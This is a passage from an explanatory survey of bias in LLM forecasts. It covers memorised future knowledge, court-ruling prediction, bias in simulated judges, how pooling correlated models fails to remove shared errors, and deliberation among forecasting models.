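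The models' explanations often didn't reveal this. Kimi-K2 openly mentioned events from after the cutoff date it was given, but DeepSeek-V3.1 sometimes gave a sensible argument that cited only the supplied figures, and only its different answer for 2030 revealed the problem.

In the 2008 example, the models mostly revealed knowledge of the three years before the forecast, such as the stress in the banking system, rather than of what came after. A forecaster working in November 2008 would have known this too. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test in which the ban starts on the day of the forecast. The models failed again, but this test can't separate knowledge of the future from ordinary knowledge of the time. At least one response clearly used knowledge of the future. With the date set to August 2008, Qwen3 explained its inflation forecast by citing the sharp fall in oil prices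 in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model could also fail the test without remembering anything, if it expects the economy of 2030 to work differently. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev compared answers for various future dates up to 2035, which no model can know about. These answers also differed somewhat, but usually much less than the answers for true and fake dates. The main exceptions were some of Qwen3's growth and inflation forecasts. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model isn't using memory, because the same memory could affect both versions. The tests show that the ban doesn't work, but they don't measure how much memory improved the forecasts.

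In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Gao, Jiang and Yan link memory to accuracy more directly by estimating how likely a model is to have absorbed the outcome for a given company on a given date. The estimate drops to almost zero right after the training data ends. Before that point, the model's forecasts of share returns and company investment were more accurate for the cases it was more likely to remember, as we would expect if it relied partly on memory.

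Changing a model's internal activity may reduce its use of later knowledge. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, identified patterns of activity that accompany reasoning about what was known at the time. Strengthening those patterns substantially reduced the use of later knowledge and left general reasoning intact. Changing the patterns that seemed to carry the later knowledge itself had no effect.

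### Estimates made before the figures come out

To rule out leakage, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on figures that had not yet been published. For six months, the models estimated 16 US indicators, including growth, inflation and employment, every hour until the official release. The best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, though results varied widely by indicator.

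The main score compares how well an estimate and the economists' consensus predict the stock market's reaction to the release. A score of zero means they predict it equally well, which would also happen if a model copied the consensus. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it.

GPT-5's result is better evidence of skill than any test on past data, but it is much weaker evidence about bias, because the score ignores the direction of errors. Six months also provide only about six releases of a monthly indicator and two of quarterly growth, far too few to detect bias in forecasts of any one indicator.

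## Legal questions

An LLM can answer three questions about a legal dispute: what the law is, how the court should rule, and how the court will rule. Only the last is a forecast. Judges make mistakes, disagree with one another and sometimes bend a rule to avoid an unfair result, so a model that correctly works out how a court should rule can still mispredict the ruling.

### When a verdict passes for a forecast

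Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law governs a claim over a road accident, an exercise that 61 US federal judges had completed in an earlier study. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 applied the legally correct rule every time, while the judges applied it in 52% of cases.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 such rulings. The correct rule favours the defendant in all of them, but the defendant wins only 52. If the model works out the legally correct answer and reports it as its forecast, it gives the defendant a chance of nearly 100% each time, and its mean signed error is about +0.48. Knowing more law wouldn't reduce the error, because the model already has the law right. If the correct rule favoured each side equally often, the errors for plaintiffs and defendants would cancel, so a tester would have to measure errors towards the legally correct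 result to notice the bias.

That example is extreme. Judges may take more care in court than in an experiment, and Posner and Saran didn't ask GPT-5 to forecast anything. Models don't always answer like a textbook either. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) found that LLMs judging whether someone had been negligent, like ordinary people, gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, although legal textbooks teach the opposite. A model that substitutes its own verdict could err towards the textbook or towards popular opinion, depending on how the question is put.

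Prompts can encourage models to confuse deciding a case with forecasting the decision. In a test in the National Law Review, three legal AI tools had to decide a pending case as the Supreme Court and also predict each justice's vote.

A model that forecasts its own vote instead of the justices' would probably underrate the conservative side in Supreme Court cases that divide the justices along party lines. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the justices' votes in 1,749 cases with how 40 LLMs said they would have voted. Most of the models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, but Republicans appointed six of the nine current justices.

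### Forecasts of Supreme Court rulings

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026), the best test of actual forecasts, found a different error. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court went on to settle on narrow, technical grounds. The test covered every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term started, so they can't have learned the rulings in training. Much of their accuracy on individual votes came from knowing the justices' usual alignment rather than from analysing the case.

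An informal test on the previous term suggests how large this error can be. *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, an essay from Next Big Idea Club, describes giving a popular AI model the briefs from each case. The model predicted a unanimous ruling in 21% of cases and a 6–3 split in 42%, but 42% of the rulings were unanimous and 15% were 6–3. Naming only the most likely result in each case doesn't explain this error, because that tends to exaggerate the most common result, which was unanimity. The essay doesn't name the model, which may have seen some of the rulings in training, though that should have improved its predictions.

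These errors in predicting how the votes divide don't always change the predicted winner. If a model predicts a 6–3 conservative victory and the conservative side wins 9–0, it gets the winner right and three votes wrong. If the liberal side wins 9–0, it gets the winner and six votes wrong. Expecting too much division could therefore make a model overrate the conservative side, whereas forecasting its own vote would make it overrate the liberal side.

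Accuracy figures for the Supreme Court need a baseline, because it usually rules for the petitioner, the party that asked it to hear the case. Always predicting a win for the petitioner would be right about 60% of the time according to *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023), and at least 66% according to Legalytics. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used an older kind of statistical model on nearly two centuries of rulings. The model predicted 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes correctly.

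Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on fifteen years of the US Supreme Court's filings, arguments and decisions. For the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes correctly. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction game, got 80% of votes right but only 76% of cases. A forecaster can do better on votes and worse on cases because one wrong vote can change the predicted winner of a 5–4 case, while three wrong votes in a unanimous case may not.

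A term has about 60 cases, so the model's lead of six percentage points amounts to three or four cases. The players' result also varies a lot from year to year. The Civitas Institute puts it at 94.74% of cases for the following term, so comparing a model's score in one term with people's in another makes little sense.

Stiglitz also reports that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which makes a very large lean towards either side unlikely. But one term has too few cases to rule out a moderate lean. With 60 cases near even odds, the standard error of the mean signed error is about 0.06, so a measured lean of ten points could be due to chance. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, a contest between people and LLMs run with The Economist, covers only several cases from the term, so it is too small to show whether there is a moderate lean.

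### Why old rulings make poor tests

Testers who want more cases can use past rulings, but legal texts leak the outcome because the description of the facts often comes from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. In a study of UK employment tribunals, models at first seemed to predict rulings better than people given the same information. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns against reading this as superior legal reasoning, because the models' performance depended heavily on clues to the outcome in the text.

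A model may also remember the ruling it is asked to forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a US appeals court case in which a model gave a probability of 0.00, which was exactly right. All five claims supporting that forecast described the court's decision. With later information blocked, the probability rose to 0.15. Legal questions had less leakage on average than the other kinds tested, since the model could usually reason from older precedents. In a small sample, however, a few remembered cases can still hide a bias.

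### Simulated judges

Researchers have also asked LLMs to decide invented cases, changing one detail that shouldn't affect the decision. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two human biases. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments.

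| Detail that varied | What the model gave | Effect on models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad, or returns it | The student's moral character, out of 9 | +0.5 to +1.9 for the victim | +0.5 |
| A prestigious or an ordinary company discriminates against staff | Compensation | 1.6 to 3 times as much from the prestigious company | 3 times as much |
| A doctor or a receptionist steals from patients | Sentence | −0.3 to +1.1 years for the doctor | +0.7 years |
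| An expert witness comes from Ohio State or Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | +0.1 to +0.6 with the Ohio State expert | +1.5 |

The models showed at least as strong a victim effect as people, and mostly weaker halo effects. Liu also reports that, unlike people, they didn't rate a sexual assault victim lower when she had first consented to intimacy. But only two models rated both versions of the victim, and they gave both the maximum score of 9, so the scale could not show a difference in her favour. Each comparison rests on a single story and about ten answers per version, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several, so the results are best read as examples of what can happen.

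A less biased model can be worse at forecasting what juries will award. Suppose juries make prestigious companies pay three times as much as other companies, and the model would make them pay twice as much. If the model gives its own figure as a forecast, the forecast will be a third too low whenever the defendant is prestigious.

The same problem arises with child custody. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a description of a divorcing Czech couple with two children. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In each prompt, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. The models had to say what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent, and answered each prompt 20 times.

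The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem. Parent2 differs from Eve only in name (both took parental leave), so the last column shows how much of the gap comes from the names.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | +5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | +14.7 |
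| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 |

Three of the models treated the mother more leniently when she had a woman's name. Across all four models, the largest gap was in the case where one parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent. Eve got 63% of the parenting time when she moved them, and Adam got 43% when he did. Most of that gap remained with neutral labels (59% and 46%), so the names can't explain all of it. Harašta and colleagues call the results preliminary and didn't test them for statistical significance.

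Claude Haiku's figures look odd. A parent who was violent towards the other got 27% as Adam, 29% as Parent1 and 30% as Parent2, but 68% as Eve, which is roughly what the *non-violent* parent got in the other versions. Controlling behaviour towards the children shows the same reversal, with 60% for Eve and 35–38% for the rest. The model may have favoured violent mothers, but a script that sometimes recorded Adam's share as Eve's would produce the same numbers. This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally didn't keep the models' full answers.

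In 2024, Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases and custody to both parents in 27.4%. So even if the models do favour mothers, that preference may make their forecasts of the courts more accurate, though it may be unfair in a recommendation. For a parent with depression, the models recommended close to an even split, which would often be a poor prediction if courts treated such parents as they treat others.

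*TriBench-Ko* (2026) cites JudiFair, a larger study of simulated rulings that tested what 16 LLMs would decide given 177,100 sets of case facts. JudiFair also found widespread bias and inconsistency across 65 demographic and procedural details.

### Shared mistakes about Colombian law

Models also make mistakes about what the law is, and they often make the same ones. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the worst 57.7%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

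A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model. But the vote beat 11 of the 15, and the average model scored about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote would have scored about 98% if the models' errors had been independent, so shared errors lowered its score by about 14 percentage points.

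At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The result therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answers.

The 87% figure may overstate how often the models share misconceptions. If it is the average share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be fairly high even without shared misconceptions. Two models that err at random among three wrong options would average 67% on that measure, and a single erring model always scores 100%. Some of the hardest questions were also faulty or relied on a document the models didn't have. Still, the low score of the majority vote confirms that the models often fail together. If several forecasters misread the same statute, they would carry that mistake into their forecasts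 of the ruling, and their agreement would make those forecasts look more reliable than they are.

### What published judgments leave out

Models learn about courts largely from published judgments and commentary on them, which cover an unusual selection of disputes. Most obviously, they leave out cases that settle. Suppose 100 people sue their employers, 70 settle, and the courts rule for 15 of the other 30. In the judgments, employees win half the time. But the right starting estimate of the chance that a court will rule for an employee who has just sued is 15%. A model that answers 50% for all 100 has a mean signed error of +0.35.

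Settlement also changes which cases reach judgment. Stiglitz discusses a theory by the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein that parties usually settle when one side is very likely to win, because a trial would only add costs. Judges are then left with mostly close cases. An employee with an excellent claim would badly underrate her chances at trial if she relied on a statistic that half of such claims succeed. In most of Stiglitz's forecasts, the probability of reversal is a little above 50%, which fits the theory. But the Supreme Court picks its own cases, so this is weak evidence about ordinary trials.

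The Supreme Court overturns most of the decisions it reviews, partly because it tends to take cases where it doubts the decision. A model that learned about appeals mainly from famous Supreme Court cases would expect too many reversals in courts that have to hear routine appeals. Where courts publish only the rulings they consider new or important, routine rulings are missing from the training data too. If most of those are dismissals, a model will overestimate the chance of winning.

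Old judgments can mislead a model even when the record is complete. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012, so a model that had learned that rate would have overestimated the 2024 rate by 22 percentage points.

The record is also much fuller for some countries and languages than for others. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 sets of legal test questions. Only six covered Latin America, and all six were Brazilian and in Portuguese. Training text is probably uneven in a similar way. "TriBench-Ko" cites a study of US federal cases in which LLMs made up legal information at rates that varied with the level of the court and the prominence of the case. An LLM trained on little text about a local court may base its forecast on American law or on the habits of better-known judges. The resulting error could favour either side, depending on how the local rules differ.

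Court statistics are a better source of base rates than published judgments, because they can include cases that ended without one. A forecaster could start from the share of similar claims that reach a ruling and the share of those that succeed, then use the published judgments to decide how the case at hand differs.

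## Why pooling several models leaves shared errors in place

A forecaster who doesn't trust one model can ask ten and average their answers. Averaging reduces random errors, which tend to cancel, but not errors that the models share. If every model puts the chance of a ceasefire ten percentage points too high, the average is too high by the same amount. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which is hard to measure even when the models answer without reading each other's reasons.

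### What an average removes

Suppose *N* forecasters answer the same questions, and forecaster *i* makes an error of *b* + *e*ᵢ. The bias *b* is the same for everyone. The random part *e*ᵢ averages zero over many questions and has standard deviation *s*, and any two forecasters' random parts have correlation *r*. The error of the average forecast is *b* plus the average of the random parts. To find the variance of that average, add up *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then divide by *N*². Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

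MSE = *b*² + *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

If forecasters share a bias of *b* = 0.10 and their random errors have a standard deviation of *s* = 0.20, a single forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.05. Averaging ten forecasters reduces it to 0.014 if their random errors are independent, but only to 0.0392 if those errors have a correlation of 0.7.

| Forecasters | MSE at *r* = 0 | MSE at *r* = 0.7 | Effective number at *r* = 0.7 |
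|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 1.42 |

The last column is the effective number of forecasters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), which is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same random error as the group's average. It can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.43 here, however large the group is.

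The effective number doesn't measure bias. A thousand independent forecasters who are all biased ten points too high have an effective number of 1,000, but their average has the same ten-point bias. If their biases differ, the average has the mean of those biases, so pooling offsets bias only when some forecasters are biased in the opposite direction.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging reduces error. They asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and averaged the answers from up to 30 copies of the same model. The average of 30 copies typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

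The copies answered independently, so their random deviations on any given question were uncorrelated. But all copies of a model shared its average error on each question, and in the typical model this shared error made up 91% of the variance in errors.

Combining different models didn't remove the bias either. All 15 models' estimates were too high on average, ten of them significantly so, and the average of the 15 models was as biased as its typical member. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have shrunk them by a factor of nearly four. All the models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around two million. These were fairly small models answering questions about existing facts, so these figures may not carry over to forecasts by the best systems.

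### Three models from three companies

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from different companies but made similar errors on the 568 Metaculus questions in the study described earlier. Spiro compared their signed errors across all the questions and found a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The mean was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen. Spiro concludes that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters.

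For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. The paper prints a different formula for the variance of an average, 1/(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*), which can't be right because it falls as the correlation *ρ* rises, when the variance should rise. The figure of 1.3 may come from 1/0.77, the limit for an unlimited number of such models.

Averaging the three models would still have helped. Spiro doesn't report a Brier score for the average forecast, but the models' published biases, Brier scores and correlations imply a score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and 0.175 for the typical model. The average would still lean towards Yes by 0.11. Subtracting that lean would lower the score to about 0.138, an improvement about as large as the one from Claude to the average.

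### Why a correlation of 0.77 shows less than it seems to

When two forecasters answer the same question, both errors subtract the same outcome, so their errors move together even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Take a hypothetical case in which 40% of events happen. Two forecasters who know nothing pick their probabilities independently, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, so each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.28. The only thing the errors share is the outcome, so their covariance is 0.24 and their correlation is

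0.24/0.28 = 0.86.

That is higher than Spiro's figure, although these forecasters have no bias and share no mistakes.

Real models do know something about the events. A second invented example allows for this and reproduces Spiro's results almost exactly. Suppose 40% of events happen, and three models give an average of 68% to events that happen and 40% to events that don't. Around those averages, their forecasts vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.19. The models would have a bias of +0.11, a Brier score of 0.17 and an error correlation of 0.78, compared with Spiro's averages of +0.11, 0.175 and 0.77. These imaginary models have the same bias and skill, but no tendency to go wrong on the same particular questions. The real models may well have that tendency, but the published correlations can't establish it.

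Forecasters' errors can also be highly correlated when their forecasts are as good as possible. If two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, their errors are identical and so have a correlation of 1.

The correlation doesn't measure the shared lean either, because calculating it means first subtracting each model's mean error. Three models could all lean 20 points towards Yes without raising the correlation. The evidence for a shared lean in Spiro's data is that all three mean errors are positive.

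Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations from earlier research of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if those people forecast similar yes/no events, because a shared outcome would raise their correlation too. The best benchmark would be individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

Several other measures would avoid the problem, or at least reduce it:

- **Separate the outcomes.** Calculate the correlation among questions that resolved Yes, then among those that resolved No. The outcome is constant within each group, so it can't create a correlation. In both invented examples the result would be zero.
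- **Shuffle the forecasts.** Randomly reassign one model's forecasts among questions with the same outcome. This keeps the model's accuracy but breaks any link to the other models' errors on particular questions. The real correlation can then be compared with the shuffled one.
- **Use a better forecast in place of the outcome.** Subtract the market price or the Metaculus community forecast from each model's forecast. Errors in that benchmark would still create some correlation, but much less than a 0 or a 1 does. Spiro already has the community forecasts needed for this.

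The first two measures still count knowledge that the models rightly share, since good forecasters all give high probabilities to likely events. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) makes this point about its own results on asset returns, where forecasts from different AI set-ups had correlations between 0.38 and 0.70. It attributes these correlations to shared assets and market conditions as well as to possible similarities between models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) takes another approach, comparing training methods with a statistical model that separates bias, useful information and noise.

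Tests on other tasks suggest that models do share mistakes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, some of the correlation between models' errors could arise because models that guess near a million whatever the question will all be too high on small quantities and too low on large ones. After removing that trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question.

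In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about the answer, the correlation fell to 0.06.

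Some of those mistakes also went in the same direction, and a vote can't correct a bias that all the models share. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. About half of their answers to those 51 were "contradiction", which was the right answer to only 16.5% of the full set.

### Preference tuning and repeated answers

Models may share errors because they are trained in similar ways. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that preference tuning is the main cause. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and varying the number of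 copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

The copies could see the current price before betting, which might have made them more alike. But the correlation between copies was still 0.59 in separate runs without a market, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

To look for the cause, Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after Direct Preference Optimization, a common preference-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The correlations below are between repeated answers from the same model.

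| Model size | Stage | Error correlation | Effective number for ten copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Before | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| | After | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | Before | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| | After | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |

This is good evidence that preference tuning makes a model repeat itself more. It doesn't show that tuning makes different companies' models more alike, because each correlation compares a model with itself.

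A higher correlation between copies of a model doesn't have to make the group's answer worse. Suppose that before tuning, a model picks the right answer 80% of the time on one question and 20% of the time on another. After tuning, it always picks whichever answer it used to favour. The correlation between copies rises from 0.36 to 1, and the effective number of independent copies in a group of ten falls from 2.4 to 1. But both before and after tuning, the majority of a large group would be right on the first question and wrong on the second.

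When 80% of copies choose an answer, the split suggests a probability of about 80%. If the group then becomes unanimous, it loses that sign of doubt and its answer suggests certainty. This loss could matter more for forecasting, which depends on good probabilities, than for choosing the right answer.

The result is also difficult to apply to forecasting because the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and none concern future events. Models trained on similar text are especially likely to share errors on a test like this, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the correlations.

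One experiment on different models found no such increase. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used GRPO, the reward-based method described earlier, to train three open models to judge which of two answers is better. Using two prompts per model gave six judges, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.174 before training and 0.153 afterwards. The training was much lighter than a developer's full post-training and used a different method, so the result doesn't contradict the Tulu comparison. But it suggests that training on preferences won't necessarily make different models share more errors.

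### Mixing models and roles

Using different models reduces the correlation more than adding copies of one does. Begin and colleagues ran four models of similar size, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. For a group of ten, the lower correlation raises the effective number from 1.4 to 2.2.

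Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian or domain expert, worked nearly as well. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and the effective number rose from 1.6 to about 2. Market accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but the uncertainty on each figure is more than five points, so the gain may be due to chance.

Begin and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Giving the copies different temperatures reduced the correlation to 0.45, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. In a separate test of the model outside the market, a very high temperature raised the effective number for ten copies to 3.4, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. A higher effective number isn't necessarily an improvement, because adding random errors lowers the correlation without removing the errors the copies share.

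Hossain and colleagues' comparison of more and less capable judges supports the same point. All the judges assessed the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which the preferred answer in each pair is known.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
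| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The three frontier models have the lowest effective number and the best majority vote. Anyone choosing a group by its effective number alone would pick the mixture, which was slightly less accurate. (Counting ties as wrong lowers the score of the ten open judges.)

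Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the high correlation between frontier models' errors. If the key marks the wrong answer as preferred in 4% of the pairs, good judges will all appear to err on those pairs. Three judges, each with an apparent error rate of 8%, would then have an error correlation of nearly 0.5 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the open models, but label errors affect the correlation between accurate judges much more because those judges make so few mistakes of their own.

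A group can also do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's three main datasets, the nine judges' majority vote was 77.7% accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 84.2%. In the Colombian law test, too, the majority vote did worse than the best model, though it beat most of the others. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that increasing the votes from one to five raised a small Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

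### When pooling improves forecasts

The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the mean Brier score of the models being averaged. On any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the models' mean squared error minus the mean squared distance of their forecasts from the average. If two models give 0.5 and 0.7 to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.17. Both forecasts are 0.1 from the average of 0.6, so the mean squared distance is 0.01 and the average forecast's squared error is 0.16.

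The gain from averaging therefore comes entirely from disagreement between the forecasts. Adding ten points to both forecasts would leave their disagreement unchanged, so averaging would not remove the extra ten points.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the team of five forecasts that did best on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The forecasts came from a pool of five models with access to search results. The best team had two forecasts from an open model that the researchers' company, Mantic, had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

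Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower than the best team with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same questions they used to score it, and gave no margins of error, so Grok's advantage could be smaller on new questions. They measured disagreement between forecasts rather than between errors, so their measure of diversity doesn't have the shared-outcome problem, but it can't distinguish a model that has different information from one that is wrong in a different way.

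A larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 LLMs. It sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, then paired the weaker models within each group. A simple average did at least as well as both members in 66% of the 1,121 pairs, but matched the group's strongest model in only 6%. With a weight for each model learned from other questions, these figures rose to 96% and 28%. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model improved results little further.

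In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weighted pair matched or beat the strongest model. A typical group had about 70 pairs to choose from, so some of those successes may be luck. The researchers also split the questions at random, so closely related ones could appear in both the training and the test data.

The weights in this study can also correct a shared bias, because they don't have to add up to 1. If two models both give a 50% probability to events that happen 40% of the time, weights of 0.4 each produce a forecast of 40%, while a simple average stays at 50%. The advantage of learned weights over a simple average therefore shouldn't all be credited to diversity. Combining different forecasts does seem to help as well, since Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the models individually can't generally explain their results.

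The same issue is more serious in Douven (2026), *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, which asked 15 models about events from the prediction site Manifold without letting them search. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs, the simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A logistic regression trained on the models' answers to 160 older questions scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

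Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors. His evidence is that models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger regression weights, positive or negative, while accuracy had little effect on the weights. The correlation between weight size and independence was 0.48, but with only 15 models that could be chance.

Most of the regression's improvement over the simple average probably came from avoiding confident mistakes. Answering 50% every time would have achieved 0.063 of its 0.072-point gain. Douven's simplest formula, based on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression. That formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, which keeps it from making confident mistakes.

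Combining the models may have added some information too. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression gave the first a higher probability 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average. That suggests some ability to tell the events apart, though 94 questions are too few to measure it precisely.

### Correcting the bias separately

Averaging leaves a shared bias in place, so the bias has to be corrected separately. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a general work on combining forecasts, recommends removing any bias from the forecasts before combining them. With LLMs, this means measuring the mean signed error on resolved questions and subtracting it, since comparing the models with each other can't reveal a bias they all share.

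A single correction doesn't fix errors that vary from question to question. Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted their models' estimates using questions with known answers, which removed the overall bias but not the larger errors that each model made on particular questions. In the earlier example, the forecaster's opposite biases on ceasefires and court rulings cancel out, so a single correction would change nothing. Averaging that forecaster with models that have the same two biases wouldn't help either. Correcting the biases would take enough resolved questions to measure each one separately.

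## What changes when forecasters read each other's forecasts

Averaging can't remove a mistake that every model makes, but a discussion might. In deliberation, forecasters see each other's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own, so one that spots a misread question can persuade the rest, though a persuasive mistake can spread the same way. Experiments give some idea of how deliberation affects the accuracy of LLM forecasters, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect on their directional bias.

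### A round of deliberation

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used a simple version with three models. Each model first receives the question, its resolution criteria and some background information, and writes its reasoning and a probability without seeing the others' answers. It then receives the other two forecasts with their reasoning, along with instructions to consider which arguments it missed, whether they are convincing and how far it should move. The instructions also say that it needn't change its forecast. The model then gives a new probability. The group's forecast is the median of the three probabilities, both before and after this exchange.

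Other designs change how the models communicate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) puts three models in a simulated chat room, where they exchange short messages until they agree, for at most ten rounds. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a mediating model gives the panelists an anonymous summary of their estimates and arguments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) replaces discussion with a supervising model that reads all the forecasters' reasoning and looks for disagreements.

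### When the group's bias stays the same

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 40%, 50% and 90%, which average 60%. If each adopts the average, all three forecast 60% and the average doesn't change. If each moves only halfway to it, they forecast 50%, 55% and 75%, which still average 60%. So if the group's average was ten points too high before the exchange, it is still ten points too high afterwards.

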